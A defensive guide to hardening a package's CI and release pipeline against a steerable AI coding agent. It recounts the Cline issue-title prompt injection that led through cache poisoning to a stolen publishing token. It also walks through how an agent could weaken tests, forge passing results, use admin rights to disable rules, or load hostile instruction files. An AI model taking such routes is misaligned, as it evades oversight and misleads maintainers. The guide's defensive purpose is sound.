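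Giving CI a separate account does not by itself protect that account's credentials. In a 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used GitHub action, the attackers stole credentials from a CI runner. According to Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, these included a personal access token for the project's bot account. The project had given its automation a separate account, but the token was on a machine that also ran other people's code.

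The defence is to assume that an attacker controls every test job and to keep anything worth stealing out of it. Test jobs get no secrets, and their token can only read the source, which is already public. Each job starts on a fresh runner, so it cannot leave a modified program behind for the next one. The release job runs on a different machine and runs only reviewed code. An attacker who takes over a test job can still waste computing time and falsify that job's result.

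A separate CI identity does not prevent false test results. The author of a change controls the code that runs during its tests, so hostile code can make its own tests pass without touching any credential. Running the main branch's copy of the tests helps a little, but code can still detect a test and behave well while it runs. A pass is therefore good evidence that a change is free of accidental errors, but poor evidence that untrusted input did not steer the agent that wrote it. Someone has to read the change to catch hostile code.

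Keeping unreviewed code out of the release job is hard because a build usually downloads dependencies that the maintainers have never read. The maintainers can split the work into two jobs, one that builds the package without any publishing credential and one that uploads the finished file without running anything in it. A malicious dependency could still corrupt that release, but it could not steal the credential and publish others.

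### Job tokens and app tokens

On GitHub, each job receives its own temporary token, GITHUB_TOKEN, and the workflow's "permissions" key sets what the token may do. An owner can set this key for a whole workflow or, as GitHub recommends, for each job. When the key is present, every permission it does not list is off except read access to basic metadata, according to GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*. The package's test job needs only permission to read the repository's contents.

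The job is also the smallest unit that can have its own permissions. GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs* explains that, within a job, every action and command that uses the token gets the access the owner specified. If one job runs the tests and then comments on the pull request, the tests can comment too. The maintainers should post the comment from a second job and turn off the checkout setting that leaves the token on the runner's disk.

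An agent that runs outside CI needs a credential of its own. GitHub suggests considering a GitHub App instead of a personal access token. An app has fine-grained permissions and short-lived tokens, and does not depend on one person's membership. Personal SSH keys are worse than personal access tokens because they give read and write access to every repository their owner can reach.

If a workflow opens a pull request with GITHUB_TOKEN, GitHub asks for approval before running the pull request's workflows. With an app token, GitHub runs them immediately, which is convenient for an agent's fixes and safe as long as the test jobs hold nothing valuable. Creating app tokens also requires the app's private key. GitHub's instructions for using an app inside a workflow tell owners to store this key as a secret. If they make it available to the whole repository, anyone who can push a branch may be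 able to obtain it.

### Which triggers expose secrets

Whether an outsider's pull request can reach a secret depends mainly on the event that starts the workflow.

| Trigger | Source of the workflow file | Secrets and token | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pull_request, from a fork | The pull request | No secrets, read-only token | Wasted computing time |
| pull_request, from a branch in the repository | The pull request | Repository secrets, token as configured | The branch's author writes a workflow that takes the secrets |
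| pull_request_target | The default branch | Secrets, token that can write | A step runs the pull request's code |
| workflow_run | The default branch | Secrets, token that can write | A step runs files from an outsider's earlier job |
| issues and issue_comment | The default branch | Secrets, token that can write | An agent or script acts on a stranger's text |

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains why the two triggers get different access. With `pull_request`, a stranger may control the workflow file, so GitHub withholds everything of value. With `pull_request_target`, the workflow comes from the default branch (usually main), so GitHub can safely provide secrets for jobs such as labelling. A maintainer who wants to test strangers' code with a secret may then add a step that fetches the pull request. Fetching is harmless by itself, but if a later step builds or tests the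 fetched code, that code runs with the repository's secrets. This mistake is known as a "pwn request".

The workflow_run trigger starts a workflow when another has finished. GitHub (2020) introduced it so that a first workflow could examine a pull request without access to secrets and a second, with access, could post the result. This design is sound if the second workflow treats the first one's output as data. If it executes any of that output, an outsider who opens a pull request may be able to run code with access to the secrets.

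GitHub has tightened these triggers several times. Since December 2025, pull_request_target has always taken its workflow from the default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) presents this as a way to fix a vulnerable workflow without updating every outdated branch. In June 2026, GitHub released version 7 of its checkout action, which does not fetch a fork's pull request in the two riskiest triggers unless the owner opts out. A workflow can still fetch the same code with another tool, and the restriction doesn't cover issue_comment.

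GitHub also plans to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026. In late November the block was still in a trial mode that only recorded which runs it would have stopped. Repositories with their own trigger policy will keep it, so nothing will change for an owner who has already allowed the trigger.

### Secrets that any branch can reach

The second row of the table applies to the package's agent. The maintainers let it push to its own branches in their repository. This permission is broader than it seemed, because a workflow that runs on a push or an internal pull request comes from the pushed branch. Whoever pushes the branch can write a workflow that uses any secret stored for the whole repository, before anyone merges the branch.

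Branch protection does not prevent this, because it controls what reaches the main branch, and the hostile workflow does not need to reach it. Conference Intel's *Not So Secret* reports that Amiran Alavidze, who directs security engineering at the communications company Zello, demonstrated the problem at a 2025 conference. An older edition of GitHub's security guide warns that any user with write access can read all secrets configured in the repository. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that secrets scoped to a repository or organisation are difficult to use safely, and said it planned more narrowly scoped ones.

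Environment secrets already narrow the exposure. An environment is a named target, such as "release", with its own secrets and rules about which branches may use it. According to *Secrets reference*, GitHub reads repository secrets when it queues a run, but reads environment secrets only when a job that names the environment starts. If the owner restricts "release" to the main branch, a job from the agent's branch that names "release" never starts. The owner can also require a person to approve the job before it receives the secrets.

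Alternatively, the maintainers can remove the agent's write access and let it work in a fork, like any outside contributor. CI then runs its pull requests without access to secrets, and the agent can still propose the same changes as before. This is the better choice for the package because the maintainers don't have to remember to put every future secret in an environment.

Two newer controls help, though neither replaces these measures. Since June 2026, owners have been able to set rules on who may trigger workflows, which lets them separate the people and apps that contribute code from those that run CI. In July, GitHub began holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them in a logged-in web session. Someone with only a stolen token cannot give that approval, but a hostile workflow that GitHub does not flag still runs without it.

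### OpenID Connect instead of stored keys

OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity to another service, lets the release job publish without a stored token, so there is no stored secret to protect. Package registries call their version of this trusted publishing.

1. The maintainers tell the registry once which jobs it should accept, for example those from the package's repository that run in the "release" environment.
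2. The release job starts and asks GitHub for an identity token. The job's permissions must allow it to ask.
3. GitHub signs a short document that lists the repository, the branch, the workflow and the environment.
4. The registry verifies GitHub's signature and compares the document with the maintainers' conditions.
5. If they match, the registry gives the job a credential that expires soon afterwards, and the job publishes the package.

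The agent could push a branch whose workflow also requests an identity token, and GitHub would issue one. But GitHub fills in the token from its own records, so the token would name the agent's branch, and a registry that accepts only the main branch would reject it. An attacker who reads every secret in the repository would not find a credential that the registry accepts.

The protection depends on the conditions in the first step. If the registry accepts any job from the repository, anyone who can push a branch can publish, as with a repository-wide secret. A condition on the workflow's filename adds little, because the agent can edit that file on its own branch. The maintainers should require the "release" environment and restrict that environment to the main branch. They need both settings because, when a job uses an environment, GitHub's standard subject line contains the environment's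 name instead of the branch's. GitHub also changed the format of that line in 2026 to include permanent identifiers, so owners should take it from the current documentation rather than an old tutorial.

GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials the "number one thing" an owner can do against this kind of attack. OpenID Connect replaces them with short-lived tokens, so an attacker can't use a stolen key a week later. It doesn't make it safe to run untrusted code in the release job, because hostile code there can request a credential and publish within seconds. MeshWorld, a technical blog, therefore goes too far when it claims that a leaked token is useless by the time anyone tries to use it.

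### GitLab's equivalents

GitLab offers most of the same controls under other names.

| Purpose | GitHub | GitLab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token for one job | GITHUB_TOKEN, limited by the permissions key | CI_JOB_TOKEN, based on the permissions of the user who started the pipeline |
| Account for the agent | GitHub App | Service account, or a project access token with its own bot user |
| Code from a fork | pull_request runs without secrets | The pipeline runs in the fork's own project, with the fork's variables |
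| Secrets for releases only | Environment secrets | Protected variables, available only to pipelines on protected branches and tags |
| OpenID Connect | The id-token permission | The id_tokens keyword in a job |
| Shared cache | Read-only for triggers that outsiders can fire | Separate caches for protected and unprotected branches |
| Runners | Runner groups for chosen repositories | Protected runners, which take jobs only from protected branches and tags |

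An owner may overlook two differences. GitLab's job token gets its permissions from a user, so if a maintainer starts a pipeline on the agent's branch, the agent's code runs with a token based on the maintainer's permissions. A member can also run the pipeline for a fork's merge request in the parent project, which exposes the parent's unprotected variables to the fork's code. Defaults vary between GitLab versions and between its hosted service and self-hosted servers, so an owner should check each row against the documentation for their version.

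### How Cline's triage job reached its release job

Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations, had workflows whose identities seemed separate. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Its token could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change code. Another workflow published a nightly test version and held the publishing tokens. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of how the two workflows were connected, and *Clinejection* gives the account of Adnan Khan, the researcher who discovered the flaw.

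Any GitHub user could start the triage agent by opening an issue, and the agent had a shell. Khan showed on his own copy of the repository that an issue's title could make the agent run a stranger's code. That alone would have exposed little beyond the key for the AI model. But the triage and nightly workflows both ran on the default branch and therefore shared a cache, where jobs save files to speed up later jobs. The nightly job restored its software dependencies from the cache and ran them, and the triage job could put files there, although its workflow included no caching instructions. GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes old entries to make room, so the nightly job might not get back what it had saved.

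The separation between nightly and production releases also failed. Two of the registries tie a publishing token to the publisher, and the third ties it to a package that Cline used for both kinds of release. A nightly token could therefore publish a production version. Cline told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval, but that approval was a step in Cline's own release process. The registries did not require it, so anyone with the token could bypass it by publishing to them directly.

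Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several times to reach Cline, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry for its command-line program. The management page it used to confirm the deletion did not list the token that was still active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed the OpenClaw assistant on users' machines. It was available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is not malicious, and Cline found no other unauthorised release.

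SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly proved that the thief used the triage agent, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Khan found nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that had failed in a way characteristic of a poisoned cache, and on 10 February an anonymous correspondent told him that they had working Cline credentials. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker had found Khan's test before he published it. The flaw itself is not in doubt, because Cline's description of it matches Khan's.

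Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and it publishes to npm only through OpenID Connect. The cache change matters more for the original flaw, because with OpenID Connect alone, hostile code in the nightly job could still have published from there, though nobody could have kept a token and used it two weeks later. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs says in The Hacker News (2026) that maintainers who turn on trusted publishing must also disable publishing with ordinary tokens, because otherwise those tokens still work.

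### Caches, artifacts and self-hosted runners

The two workflows had separate tokens and were still connected, because one could write files that the other executed. This can be stated generally. Let W(x) be everything identity x can write to, and E(y) everything whose contents identity y executes. Then x can take control of y if

W(x) ∩ E(y) ≠ ∅

and such links form chains. The agent and the release job are separate only if every chain from one to the other passes through a merge that somebody has reviewed. To check this, the maintainers can start at the release job, list everything it executes, and ask who can write to each item. The source code, the workflow file and the dependencies are obvious entries, while people easily forget caches, artifacts and the runner's disk.

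On 26 June 2026, GitHub closed the direct route that Khan described. Workflows on the default branch that outsiders can trigger now get read-only access to that branch's cache. GitHub's *cache action usage* lists seven triggers that can still write to it, including push, schedule and workflow_dispatch (a manual start). Access depends on who can start the workflow, regardless of whose text it reads. If the package's agent triaged the day's issues on a nightly schedule, it would read strangers' text with write access to the shared cache, as Cline's did. The maintainers can prevent this with cache-mode, a newer setting that limits one job's access to the cache.

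GitHub neither signs nor verifies what a cache contains, so the release job cannot recognise a poisoned entry. The safest rule is that release jobs never restore a cache, which Khan also recommends because integrity matters more than a few minutes of build time. In *Help Us Improve GitHub Actions Cache Isolation*, a public discussion of the new setting, one commenter noted that a nightly build with ordinary write access could still poison a release build that reads the same cache. Cache poisoning is also difficult to investigate afterwards. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes a similar attack on another project and reports that GitHub's audit log had no record of the write.

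Other companies' caches may be isolated differently. Until September 2025, any repository in an organisation could read what another had saved in the cache provided by Depot, a build service. A private project could therefore share files with a public one without either team choosing to. Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) announced the fix.

Artifacts are files that one job saves for another, such as a test report or a package. A privileged workflow may read a stranger's test report as data, with the same care as any other outside input. The workflow should never run a program from an artifact that an unreviewed job produced, and the publishing job should accept packages only from the main branch's build.

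A self-hosted runner is a machine that the owner provides, often because it is cheaper or has special hardware. GitHub's own runners start as new virtual machines, but a self-hosted runner may keep its disk, background programs and network access between jobs. If it tests the agent's branch and later builds a release, the two identities share a computer, and separate tokens do little to protect the release. Owners who need self-hosted runners should rebuild them after every job, cut them off from internal systems, and keep a separate set for releases.

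### The three identities and their cost

For the package, the separation comes to this:

| | Proposing | Testing | Releasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what uses it | The agent | Jobs that build and test proposed changes | One job that publishes from the main branch |
| Source code | Writes to its own fork | Reads | Reads |
| Issues and pull requests | Opens, labels and comments | No access | No access |
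| Registry | No access | No access | Publishes through OpenID Connect |
| Unreviewed changes | Writes and runs them in its sandbox | Runs them in every job | Never runs them |
| Default branch's cache | No access | Reads | No access |
| Machine | Sandbox without other credentials | Fresh runner for each job | Fresh runner for each release |
| Worst result if an attacker controls it | Bad proposals and misleading comments | False test results and wasted computing time | A hostile release |

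A project with only one maintainer can have all three identities. Setting them up probably takes an experienced maintainer a day or less. The continuing drawbacks are modest. Releases build more slowly without a cache, and tests that need a secret, such as a password for a private service, cannot run automatically on the agent's changes. A maintainer has to read each change before starting those tests.

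The price of a GitHub plan matters mostly for private repositories. osipov.digital's *The Hard Truth*, a personal blog post, argues that teams on GitHub's cheaper plans cannot require approval before a job receives its secrets, so they have to trust everyone with write access. GitHub has long offered required approval free to public repositories, including the package's. Teams that lack it for a private repository can still use OpenID Connect and keep the agent in a fork.

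Owners most easily underestimate how much attention this setup needs. Within two months in the summer of 2026, GitHub changed its defaults for checkout and caches and began holding suspicious runs, so a workflow that was safe or that worked in spring may need another look. Someone also has to read security reports. Khan's report to Cline went unanswered for 39 days, and Cline fixed the flaw within half an hour of acting on it.

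## Protected rules for merging and releasing

Separate identities keep the publishing credential away from the agent, but the release job still publishes whatever is on the package's main branch. An attacker who steers the agent therefore needs to get malicious code merged into that branch. Whether this works depends on the maintainers' rules for merging and releasing, and on whether the agent can change those rules.

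### Where the hosting service reads a rule

A rule binds a party only if the hosting service reads the rule from a place that party cannot write to. Let W(x) again be everything identity x can write to, and let S(r) be everything the service reads when it applies rule r. Rule r binds x only if

W(x) ∩ S(r) = ∅

S(r) usually includes more than the rule's own text. Suppose the maintainers require a job called "test" to pass before a merge. To apply this rule, GitHub reads the setting that makes the job compulsory, the list of accounts exempt from it, and the job's result. The result depends on the workflow file that defines the job and on the tests the job runs. An agent that can write to any of these may get a change merged that the maintainers' tests would have stopped.

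W(x) also has to include whatever x could write to after changing its own permissions, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's point about O'Hara. A rule that meets the condition can still be useless, for example when the agent needs approval but the maintainers approve every request.

### Repository files and platform settings

Some of the package's rules are files in its repository, including the workflow files, the tests, and CODEOWNERS, which names the people responsible for particular paths. Other rules are settings that GitHub stores outside the repository.

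| Rule | Where GitHub reads it | Who can change it | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow for an ordinary pull request | The pull request | The pull request's author | The author empties the job |
| Tests | Usually the pull request | The pull request's author | The author weakens them |
| CODEOWNERS | The branch that would receive the change | Whoever can merge into that branch | A faulty line leaves files without an owner |
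| Branch protection, rulesets | Repository settings | Administrators and roles that may edit rules | An exemption, or an agent with an administrator's account |
| Environment protection | Repository settings | Administrators | A loose branch condition, or an administrator's override |
| Organisation ruleset | Organisation settings | People who manage the organisation's rules | It relies on a result that the pull request controls |

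One advantage of storing rules in the repository is that any change to them appears in a pull request, where other people can read it. But GitHub reads some of these rules from the same pull request they are meant to check. Platform settings avoid this problem, although an administrator can change them without review.

An attacker may not need to change a rule if they can choose which copy of it applies. For the `pull_request_target` trigger, GitHub used to take the workflow from the pull request's target branch, which the pull request's author chose. An outsider could pick an old branch whose workflow still had a vulnerability that the maintainers had fixed on main. GitHub closed this gap on 8 December 2025 by taking the workflow from the default branch instead.

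### Required reviews and code owners

An owner can protect a GitHub branch with a branch protection rule or with a ruleset, the newer form. Only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time, but several rulesets can apply together. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that the strictest version of each rule then applies. Anyone who can read the repository can see its active rulesets, so an outside auditor can check them without an administrator's account.

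Either form can require a set number of approvals before a merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an approval counts if the reviewer has write permission. Because this condition applies to accounts, a second agent whose user account has write permission could supply the approval that the maintainers expected from a person.

The maintainers should also turn on the setting that dismisses an approval if the change differs from what the reviewer saw. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless fix and then push something else to the same branch. A milder setting requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed it. GitHub considers dismissal safer for owners worried about this kind of substitution.

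CODEOWNERS adds a condition for particular files. If the owner turns on code-owner review, a pull request that touches a listed path needs approval from someone named for that path. GitHub's *About code owners* says that the service reads the file from the base branch, the one that would receive the change. A pull request therefore cannot remove its own reviewer, but the file can fail in several quieter ways:

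- GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and assigns no owner if the named account does not exist or lacks write access.
- The last line that matches a path overrides earlier ones, so a broad line near the end can cancel a careful one above it.
- Approval from any one owner is enough, however many the line names.
- GitHub looks for the file in the .github directory, then the root, then docs, and uses the first it finds. If the maintainers keep theirs in docs, a merged change that adds another in .github replaces it.

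GitHub advises naming an owner for CODEOWNERS itself or for the whole .github directory. Covering the whole directory is better for the package because it also contains the workflow files. The maintainers should also assign owners to the tests, build scripts, dependency lists and files that instruct the agent.

Rulesets can now provide much of the same protection from platform settings. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* (August 2026 edition) describes a rule that requires approvals from up to 15 teams, each for its own file patterns. The patterns are stored in the settings, so merging a bad line into a file cannot change them. The rule works only in an organisation's repositories, because personal repositories have no teams. If the required number of approvals is zero, the rule only notifies the team, which an owner could mistake for protection.

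A push ruleset is stricter still because it rejects any push to the repository or any of its forks that touches a forbidden path. GitHub offers push rulesets only for private and internal repositories, so the package cannot use one.

### Required checks and who reports them

A status check is a result that a CI job or an outside service reports for a commit. If the maintainers require the check, GitHub blocks merging until the result is acceptable. But by default, any person or program with write permission can set the state of any check, so an agent with write access could report that a check named "test" had passed without running it.

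The owner can prevent this by naming the GitHub App that must report the status. GitHub then blocks the merge if the status came from any other source. An agent that works in a fork cannot report a status to the main repository, which is another reason to keep the package's agent in a fork.

Requiring a status check to come from a specific app does not guarantee that the job did anything. All of a repository's workflows report through the same GitHub Actions app. If a pull request replaces the "test" job with an empty one of the same name, the result still comes from the expected app and is marked "success".

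Skipped jobs cause a similar problem. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists success, skipped and neutral as acceptable results. A job skipped by its own condition reports success, and a job that depends on a failed job may be skipped without blocking the merge. If a path filter skips a whole workflow, however, its checks stay pending and block the merge. The safest arrangement is for maintainers to require a final job that always runs and fails unless every earlier job succeeded.

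An organisation can avoid the empty job by requiring pull requests to pass a workflow from another repository. According to the Enterprise Cloud edition of GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the organisation selects the source repository and workflow in its settings. GitHub ignores any filters in that workflow's triggers, so a pull request cannot avoid the check by changing only certain paths. For a public project, the workflow must be in a public repository.

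GitHub (2023) released the feature with an option for organisations to choose the branch, tag or commit that supplies the workflow. Choosing a commit is safest because later edits to the source repository cannot change the rule. The feature requires an Enterprise Cloud plan, which the maintainers of a small package are unlikely to have. They can instead rely on code-owner review of .github, or use an outside CI service that stores its own configuration to report the required check.

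### Bypass lists

A bypass list names the accounts that a rule does not cover. Classic branch protection exempts administrators unless an owner turns on a separate setting to include them. With rulesets, the owner chooses which roles, teams and apps are exempt, and since May 2026 can also exempt individual users and service accounts (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub rulesets have two types of bypass. A standard bypass requires a deliberate act and leaves prominent traces in the audit record. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced the "exempt" type for trusted, high-volume automation such as migration bots. An exempt actor silently skips every rule in the ruleset. A threat model that treats an AI agent as untrusted rules out this exemption for anything that protects main, even though the agent is high-volume automation.

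Owners may have granted such exemptions because GitHub's coding agent could not sign its commits in 2025, and GitHub disabled it wherever a ruleset required signatures. GitHub offered an exemption as a workaround in *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025). If the ruleset also required reviews, the exemption covered those too. An owner who needs an exemption should put the commit-formatting rule that the agent cannot meet in a separate ruleset and exempt the agent only from that ruleset. According to GitHub's current documentation, the agent's commits are now signed, so owners can probably withdraw exemptions they granted because of missing signatures.

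### Environments that withhold credentials

Merging and releasing need separate rules, because a maintainer may merge twenty changes before deciding to publish. The "release" environment holds the conditions for publishing. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* says an owner can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, any one of whom can approve a job. Another setting stops the person who started the release from approving it.

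If an environment's branch condition is set to "protected branches only" and the repository has no branch protection rules, every branch qualifies. Naming main explicitly is safer. Administrators can override an environment's rules by default, but the owner can turn this off.

The December 2025 change also affected environments. GitHub now checks an environment's branch condition against the reference on which the job is running. An ordinary pull request runs on a temporary merge reference, so an environment that allows only main blocks it. A `pull_request_target` job runs on the default branch, so it passes the same condition even when a stranger's pull request started it. If such a job uses the "release" environment and runs the stranger's code, the branch condition gives no protection, though a required reviewer still can. The package should have no workflow that does this, and code-owner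 review of .github gives the maintainers a chance to catch one if someone proposes it.

### GitLab's counterparts

| Purpose | GitHub | GitLab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard the main branch | Branch protection or a ruleset | Protected branch, with separate lists of who may merge and who may push |
| Require approval | Required reviews | Merge request approval rules, which can exclude the author and anyone who added commits |
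| Require an expert for certain files | CODEOWNERS with code-owner review | Code Owners with a protected branch |
| Require CI to pass | Required checks, by name | "Pipelines must succeed", for the pipeline as a whole |
| Accept a result from one outside source | Check tied to an app | External status checks |
| Keep the pipeline's definition elsewhere | Organisation-wide required workflow | Configuration file in another project, or a pipeline execution policy |
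| Guard releases | Environment protection | Protected environments with deployment approvals |

GitLab's requirement covers the whole pipeline, so a merge request that deletes the test job can still produce a pipeline that succeeds. It is therefore more important to keep the pipeline's definition in another project that the agent cannot write to. Several of these features need a paid plan. GitLab's *Code Owners*, for version 17.6 (late 2024), lists the Code Owners feature as available only on the Premium and Ultimate tiers, and owners should check the current terms.

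### Separated duties in Copilot cloud agent

Separation of duties means that no one party can both make a consequential change and approve it. GitHub builds this into its Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent), which takes a task from a user, works on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request. GitHub divides the work as follows:

| Duty | Who performs it | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
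| Request the change | A user with write access | The agent never receives comments from users without it |
| Write the change | The agent | It can push to one branch only |
| Start the workflows | A user with write access | They wait for this person by default |
| Approve the change | A reviewer other than the requester | The requester's approval does not count |
| Merge the change | A person | The agent cannot approve, merge, or mark its draft as ready for review |

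Barring the requester from approving the change closes a gap in a simple two-person rule. If a maintainer could ask an agent for a change and then approve it, the repository would record an author and a reviewer although only one person had been involved. Someone who had stolen that maintainer's account could do the same. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* confirms that another reviewer has to approve. A sole maintainer cannot meet this requirement, so she would have to require pull requests but not approvals, and read each change herself before merging it.

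The workflows wait for approval because they run the agent's code and may hold secrets. GitHub tells the person who starts them to look especially for changes to workflow files. Administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement since March 2026, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes this as accepting some risk in exchange for faster feedback. Because the agent's branch is in the repository itself, turning off approval is reasonable only if there are no repository-wide secrets and the job tokens are read-only.

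GitHub has also begun to let an AI reviewer approve changes. In August 2026, Copilot code review, which is separate from the cloud agent, became able to review pull requests by bots, including that agent (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that the reviewer's approvals could count towards the required number. These approvals are off by default, lapse when someone pushes new commits, and can be limited to certain file paths.

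The announcement mentions no exception for changes that Copilot wrote. If the two features combine, the agent can write a change, the AI reviewer can approve it, and the requester can merge it, with no second person involved. The agent and the reviewer have separate identities, but they may read the same hostile text, so an injection that manipulates the agent might also manipulate the reviewer. Owners who want AI approvals could limit them to paths such as documentation and require a person's approval for tests, workflows and anything that goes into a release.

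Agent Merge, a feature of GitHub's desktop Copilot app, can complete a merge if the developer allows it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026). An integration with Microsoft Teams lets everyone in a conversation add context to a shared session, but only people with write access can have the agent change code. The German trade outlet digital-magazin.de, in *GitHub: Dritte Freigabe für Copilot-PRs aus Teams* (2026), reports that administrators can require an extra approval for pull requests started from Teams. That seems sensible, since the requester may not have written all the text that shaped the change. Rules in the repository's settings are more dependable than any product's restrictions because they apply whichever tool opened the pull request.

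### An agent weakens a test so that its change passes

Suppose the agent's fix breaks a test that checks how the package handles an empty file. The agent edits the test so that it still runs the code but accepts any result, and the CI job passes. An attacker may have prompted the edit, or the agent may have overreached.

The required check does not stop the change, because the job passed. Tying the check to an app does not help either, because the result did come from that app. GitHub has a rule in preview that blocks a merge when test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, falls too far. It would not block this edit, because the weakened test still runs the same lines.

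Code-owner review of the tests directory blocks a merge that edits a test until a maintainer approves it. The rule draws her attention to the edited test, but she still has to recognise if it now accepts too much. The rule must also cover the files that configure the tests, because an agent could otherwise exclude the test there without touching the directory.

As an automatic safeguard, the maintainers can run the main branch's copy of the tests against the proposed code, in a workflow the agent cannot edit. The original test then fails as it should. This check also blocks legitimate changes in behaviour, so a maintainer would have to merge the new version of the test first, in a separate pull request.

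### An agent's identity administers the repository

An agent that borrows a maintainer's login also administers every repository she administers, even if nobody meant to give it such power.

An agent with administrator access can get around any rule in the repository's settings. It can disable a ruleset, add itself to the bypass list, or remove the reviewers from the "release" environment. Applying branch protection to administrators stops an accidental push, but the agent can reverse that setting. It could also allow AI approvals and then request one. GitHub has let programs manage Copilot's review settings through its API since November 2026 (*Copilot code review*, 2026), so the agent may be able to do this without using the web page.

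An organisation's ruleset gives stronger protection than a repository's, because nobody can edit it from the repository's settings. It can keep the agent from pushing to main as long as the agent's account has no rights over the organisation and is not on the bypass list. But it does not protect the release, because a repository's administrators can still configure its environments. An agent with administrator rights could allow its own branch to deploy to the "release" environment. A registry that identifies the release job by that environment's name would then accept a package from the agent's branch, unless it also checks the branch.

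The reliable remedy is to give the agent an account with no admin rights. Until then, the maintainers can detect some tampering by having a separate account compare the active rulesets with a saved copy every day. That account needs only read access.

### A change makes its own test job report success

In the third case, the agent does not change the tests or the workflow, but its proposed code interferes with the test program while it runs and turns a failure into a pass.

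Most of the rules so far do not prevent this. The result comes from the expected app, because GitHub Actions did run the job. An organisation-wide workflow runs as its owners wrote it but still receives a false result. Code-owner review of the tests does not apply because no test changed. The coverage figure comes from the same job, so the hostile code could falsify that too. Ordinary required review is the only merge rule that still applies, and it depends on somebody noticing the interference in the code.

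The maintainers can make such a forgery harder by checking the outputs in a separate job. The first job runs the proposed code on a set of inputs and saves its outputs as data. The second job, which never runs the proposed code, compares those outputs with the expected answers. The first job must not have access to the answers, or the code could copy them. A pass is then good evidence that the code produces correct outputs for the test inputs, though it could still behave differently once users install it.

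### Slower work, careless approval and agents that maintain rules

Developers object that these rules slow them down, and GitHub acknowledges that the wait before workflows run does so. Much of the delay is avoidable. Test jobs with access to nothing valuable can run immediately, and one approval is enough for ordinary code. Maintainers can require code-owner review only for the few paths that define the rules, which most fixes do not touch. If an agent's pull requests often change those paths, maintainers should find out why before relaxing the rules.

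A more serious objection is that reviewers may approve changes carelessly. Approval fatigue affects pull requests as well as tool calls, and an agent can produce changes faster than a reviewer can read them. Limiting the number of pull requests the agent can have open would address this more directly than adding a second reviewer, who might assume the first had read the change. Path rules also help by flagging edits to tests or workflows, so the reviewer knows where to look.

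There is little data on how well review works on agents' changes. Human review did well in the Progent tests described earlier, but those reviewers examined permission policies, which are much shorter than most code changes. GitHub's announcement of AI approvals gives no figure for how often Copilot approves a change it should have rejected. An owner who relies on human or AI review could test it by occasionally submitting a change with a deliberate, harmless fault and recording whether the reviewer approves it.

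A catch rate understates the value of human review, because a maintainer who catches one hostile change can disable the agent and examine everything else it has proposed. The attacker therefore cannot simply keep trying.

Agents can propose changes to the rules, provided that a code owner approves them and the old rule applies until the merge. An agent can usefully update the pinned version of an action, repair a broken workflow, or add an owner for a new directory. Forbidding this would leave the maintainers with tedious work that they might neglect, and outdated workflows are a risk too. Rule changes should have their own pull requests, so that a reviewer can see what the new rule permits before any code depends on it.

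Maintainers can use the same procedure for platform settings if they keep a written copy of the settings in a separate repository. The agent proposes an edit there, a maintainer approves it, and a job with its own administrative identity applies it. That job's credential gives it the power to change every rule on the package, so the credential needs at least as much protection as the publishing credential.

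## Instruction files that the agent obeys

The package's repository also holds instruction files for the agent. A coding agent loads these files as guidance from its operator, usually before it starts work. They might explain how to run the tests, which style the code follows and which directories to leave alone. OpenAI's Codex looks for AGENTS.md, Anthropic's Claude Code for CLAUDE.md and Google's Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md, while the Cursor editor has its own rules files.

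Maintainers cannot rely on an instruction file to protect anything, because the agent can ignore it. If they write "never edit the tests without asking" in AGENTS.md, the agent will probably comply, but nothing stops it when it doesn't. By contrast, if a branch rule requires a review before merging, GitHub refuses an unreviewed merge whatever the agent tries. Maintainers also have to assume that the agent would obey a hostile version of the instruction file, because developers build agents to follow these files.

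The condition for merge rules applies here too. Let I(a) be everything that agent a loads as instructions, and W(x) everything that x can write to. A contributor x whose work nobody has reviewed cannot instruct the agent by this route if

W(x) ∩ I(a) = ∅

The maintainers decide most of what is in W(x), but the agent's developer decides what is in I(a) and may add to it in any release.

### A contribution that brings its own instructions

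Suppose the package's agent reviews a stranger's pull request. The workflow copies the proposed version of the repository onto the runner so that the agent can see the change in context. The agent starts in that directory and looks there for its instruction file. If the pull request adds or edits that file, the agent loads the stranger's text as the maintainers' instructions, even though nobody has merged it. A model trained not to trust text in pull requests may still follow these instructions, because they are presented as coming from the maintainers.

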